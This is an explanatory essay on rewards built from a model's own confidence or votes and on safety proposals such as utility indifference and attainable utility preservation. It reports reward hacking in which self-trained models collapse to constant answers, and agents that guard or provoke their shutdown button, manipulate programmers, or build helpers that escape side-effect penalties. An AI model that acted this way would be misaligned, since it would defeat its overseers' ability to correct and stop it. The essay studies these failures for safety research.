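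Rewarding low entropy has the same effect. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. Its entropy is 0.67, and would be 0 if it always gave the same answer, right or wrong. If the reward is instead the log-probability of the answer, the wrong answer gets a reward of ln 0.6, or −0.51, and the right one gets ln 0.4, or −0.92.

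The method can still help on average. If 70 of 100 questions are like the first example and 30 are like the second, the model starts with 54 correct answers on average and finishes with 70. If the proportions are reversed, it starts with 46 and finishes with 30. In both cases, its final accuracy is the share of questions on which its most common answer at the start was correct.

The AIME result fits this account quite well. Single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 12.9% of the time, but the majority answer was right on 37% of the questions, and after training the model scored 40.2%. On AMC, another maths competition, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy before training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels coming from the current model. If practice on some questions improves its answers to others, later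 votes will be more accurate than the first ones.

They also point out that 92% of the rewards on AIME were correct at the start, even though only 37% of the labels were. They call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 25, and the model's ten answers are 12 three times, 25 once, and six other numbers once each. The label is 12, which is wrong, but the six other numbers are also wrong and get a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

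The only three answers with a positive reward are wrong, so on this question the model still learns to say 12 and avoid 25. A high share of correct rewards may mean only that the model makes many different mistakes.

The method helps less on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the vote discards every answer except the most common one, and that on complex problems a discarded answer may be the correct one.

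### What happens with longer training

If each question had its own model, accuracy would stop changing once every model had settled on an answer. But one model answers all the questions, and it can reach full agreement more easily by giving the same answer to every question.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward on three sets of maths problems. At its peak, the model scored about twice as high as the original on separate competition tests. On two of the sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved for about 400 to 600 steps and reached 75% of the score that training on correct answers eventually achieved. Its performance then got much worse, while the reward from its own majority votes jumped.

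After 1,200 steps, the model replied to every prompt with a few stray words or symbols and the final answer 1. For example, it answered a question about perfect squares with "espionage" and then 1. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also collapsed on DAPO, and the smaller model collapsed on the easier MATH set after more than two passes through the data.

This is reward hacking, even though the training procedure was working properly. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward. If the most common answer to a question makes up 40% of the model's answers, the average reward is 0.4, and always giving the same answer raises it to 1, a gain of 0.6. If the most common answer already makes up 90%, the gain is only 0.1. This may be why the model collapsed sooner on the harder problems.

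Collapsed models can still work through a problem correctly before giving a wrong final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. The vote counts only final answers, so the correct working received no reward.

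The other two rewards also fail with longer training. Zhang and colleagues tested self-certainty and two kinds of entropy reward on three Qwen models. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards reduce the entropy of the model's choices. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Each step used 128 problems, so the decline began after the model had trained on about a third of the 7,500 problems. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, became rarer. A specialised maths model was an exception and kept improving.

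*Co-rewarding* (2025) compared majority vote, self-certainty and entropy on two sets of maths problems, and all three collapsed on both. The majority-vote model wrote short answers that ended in 0. The entropy model repeated a small set of tokens until it reached the length limit.

A model rewarded for low average entropy can raise its reward by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and the model adds 900 repeated tokens with an average entropy of 0.01. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.059, which improves the reward. The total rises from 50 to 59, so a reward based on the sum, which Agarwal and colleagues used, would get worse. Using the sum discourages padding, but it also penalizes length, since every extra token can only lower the reward.

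Researchers disagree about whether training on confidence helps models already trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that such models gained little or got worse, and suggest that the models' entropy was already too low for more confidence to help. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports strong gains for such models. Agarwal and colleagues stopped training early based on validation performance, so their good results don't show what longer training would have done.

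### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test, so a small set of questions with known answers (1% of DAPO) was enough to choose when to stop. This brings back some outside checking, though far less than ordinary training needs.

They also tried fixing all the labels to the original model's answers. This made training much more stable, and the model did about as well as with changing labels. A model that answers 1 to everything then earns a reward only on questions where the original majority answer was 1. But fixed labels don't help with the question that the model gets wrong 60% of the time, because the wrong answer is still the label.

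Training on easier data also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO's problems on which the model's answers agreed most with each other, which they could identify without knowing the correct answers. The model improved through three passes over these problems and did about as well as one trained on correct answers to the whole set. Its reward soon settled near 0.9, so it had little to gain from giving a constant answer. The researchers think the model could still collapse with more training.

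Test-time training on a small test seems safer for a similar reason. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the model soon settled on one answer to each. All its answers to a question then got the same reward, so it had nothing more to learn from them and didn't find the constant answer.

Later methods make agreement harder to reach with a wrong answer, or require more of it. One version of *Co-rewarding* uses rephrased questions, and another takes labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. Both were more stable than the three simpler rewards. A model that always answered 0 would still agree with itself on a rephrased question, so rephrasing presumably makes the collapse harder to reach without removing the reward for it. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts the majority answer as correct only if agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. A strict enough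 threshold would exclude the question on which the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, but not one on which it does so 95% of the time.

A rule based only on the votes cannot distinguish a popular wrong answer from a correct one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses an outside tool to check the answers, which can correct a popular mistake before its share of the votes grows. This works only where such a tool exists. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that there is still no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

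### Scoring confidence against the truth

A reward can refer to a model's confidence without encouraging the model to be overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer followed by a number q between 0 and 1, its stated chance of being right. They then compare the answer with the known correct one. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

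reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. Suppose the answer has a true probability p of being right. The average Brier score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p. The model therefore does best to report the true probability. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. The average reward for an honest report is

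p − p(1 − p) = p²

The average reward for reporting p is p², which increases with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. If it reports some other number q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For example, if the best answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 for reporting 0.7 and 0.40 for claiming certainty. An error in either direction lowers the model's average reward, whereas the businesswoman who enjoyed her optimism gained from a small overestimate.

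The reward for correctness is necessary because, under the Brier score alone, the model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, report a confidence of 0, and get a perfect score. The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises a right answer by −log q and a wrong one by −log(1 − q). The table shows the average reward for an honest report.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus log score |
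|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness would narrow the range in which worse answers score higher, but Damani and colleagues prove that no finite reward eliminates it, because the log score's penalty has no upper limit. With the Brier score, a reward of 1 for correctness is just large enough to eliminate it.

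The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone. One training set was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is measured by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

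| Training and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier score | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, same kind of question | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The model trained on correctness alone was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.37, which would be expected if it reported certainty in every answer. Rewarding only correctness does not discourage this, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the model was trained on maths and tested on other subjects, the drop in accuracy was larger, from 52.5% to 50.9%.

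A model can be well calibrated without its confidence being informative. A model that was right 62% of the time and always reported 62% would have no calibration error, but nobody could use its reports to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier-trained model gave a right HotpotQA answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On maths the figure was 67%, compared with 78% for a separate model trained only to judge the answers.

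Part of the improvement came from having the model write about its doubts before it reported a number. Without that step, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far below the 0.34 of the model trained only on correctness when that model was asked to write about its doubts. The Brier-trained model remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

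Damani and colleagues also found that majority voting was more accurate when they weighted each vote by its stated confidence. This works because the training had compared those confidences with correct answers. If the reward used the majority answer instead of the correct one, a model that answered 1 to every question and claimed to be certain would get the maximum score.

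## Safety proposals that put the agent's own estimates into its goal

Despite such failures, some safety researchers have deliberately put an agent's own estimates into its goal to remove a reason for bad behaviour. Bill Hibbard wanted agents to have nothing to gain by deceiving their own sensors. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference is meant to stop agents from interfering with an off switch, and Alexander Turner's attainable utility preservation is meant to prevent damage that the designers forgot to forbid.

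### The delusion box

An agent whose reward depends on what it observes can raise that reward by improving the world or by tampering with its observations. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled the tampering as a delusion box, a device that the agent can program to replace any observation with another. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) sets out their argument and offers an answer.

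Suppose a working box would show the agent a reward of 1 at every step, while the agent could earn an average of 0.8 without using it. If the agent assigns probability p to having such a box, using it is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore better once p is above 0.83, and the agent can get p close to 1 by exploring. Ring and Orseau argue that agents whose goal is defined by observations and agents rewarded for correct predictions would use the box too.

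Hibbard's agent calculates utility in two steps. It first looks for the program that best explains its record of actions and observations, treating shorter programs as more probable. It then scores the state of the world according to that program:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where h is the record, q is the learned model, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. Hibbard compares this to how he cares about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because of that belief. A film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

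In one of his examples, the agent essentially has to guess the position of a switch, which moves to a random position every fourth step. The agent scores 1 whenever its latest guess matches the switch. It can watch the switch on a screen, or use a delusion box to show any picture it likes there. During a training period, it learns that the switch and the picture are different things, because the picture returns to its earlier state when the agent turns the box off, so something other than the picture must have stored that state.

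If the agent watches the switch, it can predict three positions out of four and has an even chance of guessing the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. An agent that earned 1 for matching the picture would turn the box on and score 1 every time.

This protection lasts only as long as the agent needs information. The agent needs to observe only once after each random move, so it would lose nothing by using the box between those observations. Hibbard points out that in a world without chance, an agent that had learned the rules perfectly would place no extra value on observing.

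### When the learned model is wrong

Some errors in the model are ordinary false beliefs. For example, the agent's actions might happen to coincide with the switch's random moves, and the agent might conclude that its actions cause the moves. It would then predict badly, but more evidence would tend to correct the mistake.

Errors in identifying what the goal refers to can also change what the agent pursues. The designer has to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has a model that contains it. Hibbard suggests using text, pictures or recordings, which the agent must match to something in its model. If the goal assigns utility 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to recognise both John Smith and health. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps looking.

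A wrong match is more dangerous. Suppose a nursing robot trains only with patients who lie still when they are well, and matches "healthy" to "still". It may then sedate a restless patient. Further observation would help it estimate her stillness more accurately, but wouldn't necessarily reveal that stillness was the wrong goal. Hibbard allows the match to change as the model improves, but better predictions don't guarantee a better match.

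Unlike the businesswoman, the agent has no obvious way to benefit from an overly optimistic model. It fits its model to its past record and judges plans by its present model, in which pictures from the box carry no information about the switch. If it instead judged each plan by the model it would hold afterwards, it would have a reason to arrange convincing false evidence. Hibbard also proves that the agent won't rewrite its utility function to enjoy delusions. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, that its discount rate is constant, and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program.

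The definition isn't circular, because the record determines the model, the model determines the match, and the match determines the utilities the agent uses to choose an action. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two small examples but has no general proof that such agents avoid deluding themselves.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

An agent that protects its utility function, as in Hibbard's proof, will also resist programmers who want to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a simple case in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The utility function U_N scores normal work, and U_S scores shutting down properly.

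The obvious combination uses U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N otherwise. But if shutting down scores too low, the agent will try to prevent the press, and if it scores too high, the agent will try to cause one. Armstrong's idea was to add a compensating term to the utility of shutting down:

- if nobody presses the button, U = U_N;
- if somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a₁).

Here a₁ is the agent's first action, and

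f(a₁) = E[ U_N | not pressed; a₁ ] − E[ U_S | pressed; a₁ ]

Both expectations are the agent's own forecasts. The first adds the utility the agent expects it would have got from its normal work, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

Suppose normal work has a utility of 10, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can guard the button, which lowers this probability to 0.1, or behave alarmingly, which raises it to 0.9. Either action reduces utility by 1.

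| First action | No compensation, shutdown worth 1 | No compensation, shutdown worth 20 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Guard the button | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Behave alarmingly | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9 |

Without compensation, the agent tries to prevent a button press in one case and to provoke one in the other. With compensation, it does neither, however much shutting down is worth. If the programmers then press the button, the agent's second action can't change f. When shutdown is worth 1, f is 9. Shutting down then scores 10 and refusing scores 9 (if U_S gives a refusal 0), so the agent shuts down.

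Soares and colleagues avoid circularity by working backwards. The forecasts in f depend on how the agent will choose its second action, and that choice depends on U, which contains f. But f has the same value whichever second action the agent takes, so the agent can choose that action using U_S alone, then calculate f, and then choose its first action.

The effect of a forecast error depends on whether f and the agent's planning share it. If the agent wrongly believes that normal work is worth 7 and uses this figure in both, it expects 7 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it remains indifferent. If f instead contains an old forecast that is 3 too low, while the agent plans with the correct one, leaving the button alone scores 8.5 and guarding it scores 8.7, so the agent guards it. If the old forecast is 3 too high, leaving the button alone scores 11.5 and behaving alarmingly scores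 11.7, so the agent behaves alarmingly. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now expects to achieve much more if it keeps running, so it needs more compensation to stay indifferent.

The natural remedy is to keep recalculating the term, but Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a difficulty with doing this in Armstrong's original version. If the agent plans with today's term, it will disapprove of its future self for using a different one. If it plans with the future terms, any action that would make shutdown go badly also raises the compensation, so the agent behaves as though U_S didn't exist.

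### Unstoppable machines and managed news

Soares and colleagues find the same fault in their own three-step version. In their example, the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra work and lower the value of the project from 10 to 9.9. Without this feature, a press would lead to a disaster worth −1000 under U_S. The compensation would then be 10 + 1000 = 1010, which brings the total back to 10. The agent therefore leaves the feature out, and would do so however little work this saved and however bad the disaster.

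Another failure appears when the agent can link the button to good or bad luck. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the forecast of U_N given no press is 10. The compensation gives the agent that same 10 after tails, so it scores 10 however the coin lands. The agent acts as if pressing the button could prevent bad luck, even though it has no false beliefs about the coin.

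This is harmless with a coin. But an agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that the programmers would press the button. If it expected the programmers to shut it down after news it considered very good, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second failure. The first failure seems harder to fix, because the method produces indifference by offsetting losses under U_S. They add that nobody has a good definition of U_S. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped at once, but it could need to keep running for days to take the building down safely.

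Arbital describes several attempts to avoid these problems. In one, the agent assumes that the button has a 25% chance of being pressed, whatever the agent does. It could then buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning. In a variant that Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered, the assumed chance must equal the true chance given the action the agent chooses. This definition really is circular, and it can lack a fixed point.

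In the example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. If the agent assumes a 10% chance that the button will be pressed, committing to press it if the asteroid hits seems to reduce the chance of impact to 10%. But the true chance of a press is then 99%. With that estimate, pressing the button only if the asteroid misses seems better, which makes the true chance of a press 1%. The first plan then looks better again, and the agent keeps switching between the two. Olah and Taylor's actual proposal removes the assumed causal link between the asteroid and the button. According to Arbital, this probably fails too, because the agent could no longer learn from real connections between them.

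Some simple learners are indifferent to interruptions without any compensation. According to Arbital, Armstrong and Orseau found that this is true of Q-learning. A Q-learner values a situation by the best action available in the next one, even if someone keeps forcing it to do something else, so interruptions don't teach it to avoid the places where they happen. A related method called SARSA learns from the actions it actually takes and may therefore avoid those places, although a small change fixes this. Both results concern agents that can't modify themselves.

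### Goals that the agent is still learning

Shutting down is an extreme change of goal. Programmers may also want an agent to learn its goals gradually by asking people, but its current goals affect what it asks. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection (*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, 2015) and illustrates it with a problem named "Cake or Death", after a comedy sketch.

An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its mixed values.

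| How the agent evaluates its later actions | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, mixed values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then, answer sure to be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent expects to follow the answer but gets only half credit for doing so, so asking seems wasteful. In the second row, judging future actions by future values solves this problem. But in the third row, the agent knows that the answer will be "cake" and avoids asking, because until it hears the answer, deaths still have some value and are easier to produce than cake.

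Armstrong's solution resembles the rule that an honest reasoner's estimate after a test must, on average, equal the estimate before it. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each set of values later must equal the probability it assigns now. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it must already value only cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

Armstrong requires the rule to hold given any fact, because the averages alone aren't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of the easy option but doesn't know whether that is cake or death, and somebody is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. The news leaves cake and death equally likely to be right, but lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would rather not hear it. Armstrong admits it isn't clear how to build an agent that obeys the rule, and that the rule may be too strong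 to be useful.

His alternative extends utility indifference to any change of goal. When a signal tells the agent to replace utility function u with v, its new utility becomes

v − E( v | the change goes through ) + E( u | the change is blocked )

plus constants left over from earlier changes. The signal passes through a random event that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that both forecasts have a meaning. If the agent would expect 10 from u and now expects 4 from v, it gets v plus 6, and the change neither costs nor earns it anything. It works out each forecast when the change happens, before it acts on v, so this definition is not circular either.

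Before the change, the agent acts only for u. If it were going to become a baker tomorrow, it would burn all of tomorrow's flour today if this helped slightly with its present task. Armstrong calls this a feature of the set-up, since indifference requires it, but accepts that it may be undesirable. He also acknowledges that the agent may not preserve the equipment that updates its values, or may build other agents that lack it. He suggests that a small change to the method might solve these problems.

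### Keeping other goals within reach

The first two proposals require the designer to describe what the agent should care about or what a safe shutdown is. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) requires much less description. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, observe that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, hinders every goal that involves the vase. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of other goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

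The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, possibly at random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the long-run value that the agent could get under the i-th of them if it took action a in situation s and then did its best. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [ sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) | ] / [ sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅) ]

where R is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

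Suppose a factory robot could score 50 on each of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing. A shortcut that spills paint would lower these scores to 30 and 45. The changes add up to 25, a quarter of the original total of 100. Multiplying this by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.17, so the robot takes the shortcut only if it gains more than 0.17 by doing so.

The penalty covers increases in ability as well as decreases. If the programmers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing will leave it with almost no ability to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch would greatly raise its ability to pursue nearly every goal, so the penalty for doing so would be large.

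Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds with 30 random auxiliary rewards. In the first four, the agent had to avoid, respectively, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and had to avoid putting the vase back on the belt afterwards.

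| Agent | Worlds passed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | 5 | None |
| AUP, without planning | 4 | Off switch |
| AUP, penalty for decreases only | 4 | Off switch |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | 4 | Vase |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | 3 | Off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability (an earlier method) | 3 | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off switch |

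The vase failures show why the formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent that instead compares the world with one in which it never acted is penalized for as long as the vase is intact, so it collects its reward for saving the vase and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

Without planning, AUP fails the off-switch test because of how it measures ability. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, although the agent would lose 250 if it were shut down. The planning version accounts for what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing, so it measures the full difference.

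AUP refers to the agent's own estimates, but it isn't circular, because the agent can learn each Q_i from the corresponding auxiliary reward without knowing R_AUP. Turner and colleagues prove that under standard conditions these estimates converge, and therefore so do the penalty and then the agent's values for R_AUP.

The strength of the penalty, λ, must still be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to 0, so the penalty for finishing is λ. Since the reward for finishing is 1, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

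### Estimates from a neural network

The grid worlds were small enough for the agent to store a separate estimate for every situation and action. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which coloured cells grow and die according to their neighbours. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns, which had no effect on its points.

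They trained a small network to compress each screen into one number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. A second network learned the values for that reward and then stayed fixed while the agent learned its task. The table compares the results with those of a standard agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Higher | 28% of the standard agent's |
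| Building, with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 111% of the standard agent's | 39% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |

An agent with a simpler penalty for any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the four tasks, but earned less reward in all four. It usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random. AUP had the advantage of barely penalising changes the agent could easily reverse, such as moving a crate.

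AUP works in SafeLife with one arbitrary auxiliary reward, which is surprising because one of the earlier grid worlds needed about five. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the value attainable under most rewards at once. That doesn't explain why AUP did poorly in SafeLife with four or eight auxiliary rewards, and they had no explanation for it.

Bad estimates can undermine the penalty in two ways. Random errors make harmless actions look harmful. If the estimates for acting and for doing nothing have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, their absolute difference averages 1.13 even when the true difference is 0. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so noise pushes the agent towards inactivity. An estimate that overlooks some kind of damage lets the agent do that damage without a penalty. Because the agent maximises reward minus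 the estimated penalty, it will tend to pick actions whose harm the estimates understate.

The SafeLife results suggest that the quality of the estimates matters. When the researchers compressed each screen into more numbers, the auxiliary rewards became harder to learn, and side effects usually increased. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. The researchers evaluated the agents in their training environments, and the penalty did nothing to prevent serious mistakes during training.

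### Helpers that escape the penalty

Even perfect estimates leave a loophole, because the penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve. The agent could build a powerful helper to pursue its main goal, and design it to assist or obstruct the agent's pursuit of any auxiliary goal just enough to leave every Q_i unchanged. Building the helper would then incur no penalty. From then on, the helper would work whether or not the agent acted, so the damage it did would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

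AUP should normally penalize an agent for building such a helper. A capable machine is useful for many purposes, so having one should raise the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, while the materials and time spent building it should lower that ability. But an agent that knows how the penalty works can build a helper designed to cancel these effects. It would have to finish the helper before the penalty for the intermediate steps adds up, which was far beyond the abilities of any agent in the grid worlds or SafeLife.

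### Scores from outside the agent

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the agent's estimates with scores from separate overseers, which can be smaller models, simple rules or any other source of numbers. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for a safe default, such as doing nothing. This avoids having to learn what the agent could achieve under each auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati point out that Turner's method has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often failures occur.

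Their system adjusts λ after every action:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an action that causes a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. One failure therefore offsets 19 successes, which corresponds to a failure rate of one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays within the target, even in an environment that works against the system, provided that a large enough λ makes the agent fall back on a default that is in fact safe. They report that failure rates closely matched the targets in tests on programming tasks and text-based games.

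The guarantee covers only losses that the system can observe after the action. It also fails if the overseers all give a harmful action the same score as the default, because the penalty is then 0 and no value of λ will stop the agent. But the agent can't remove the penalty just by changing its own forecasts, because the scores come from the overseers.
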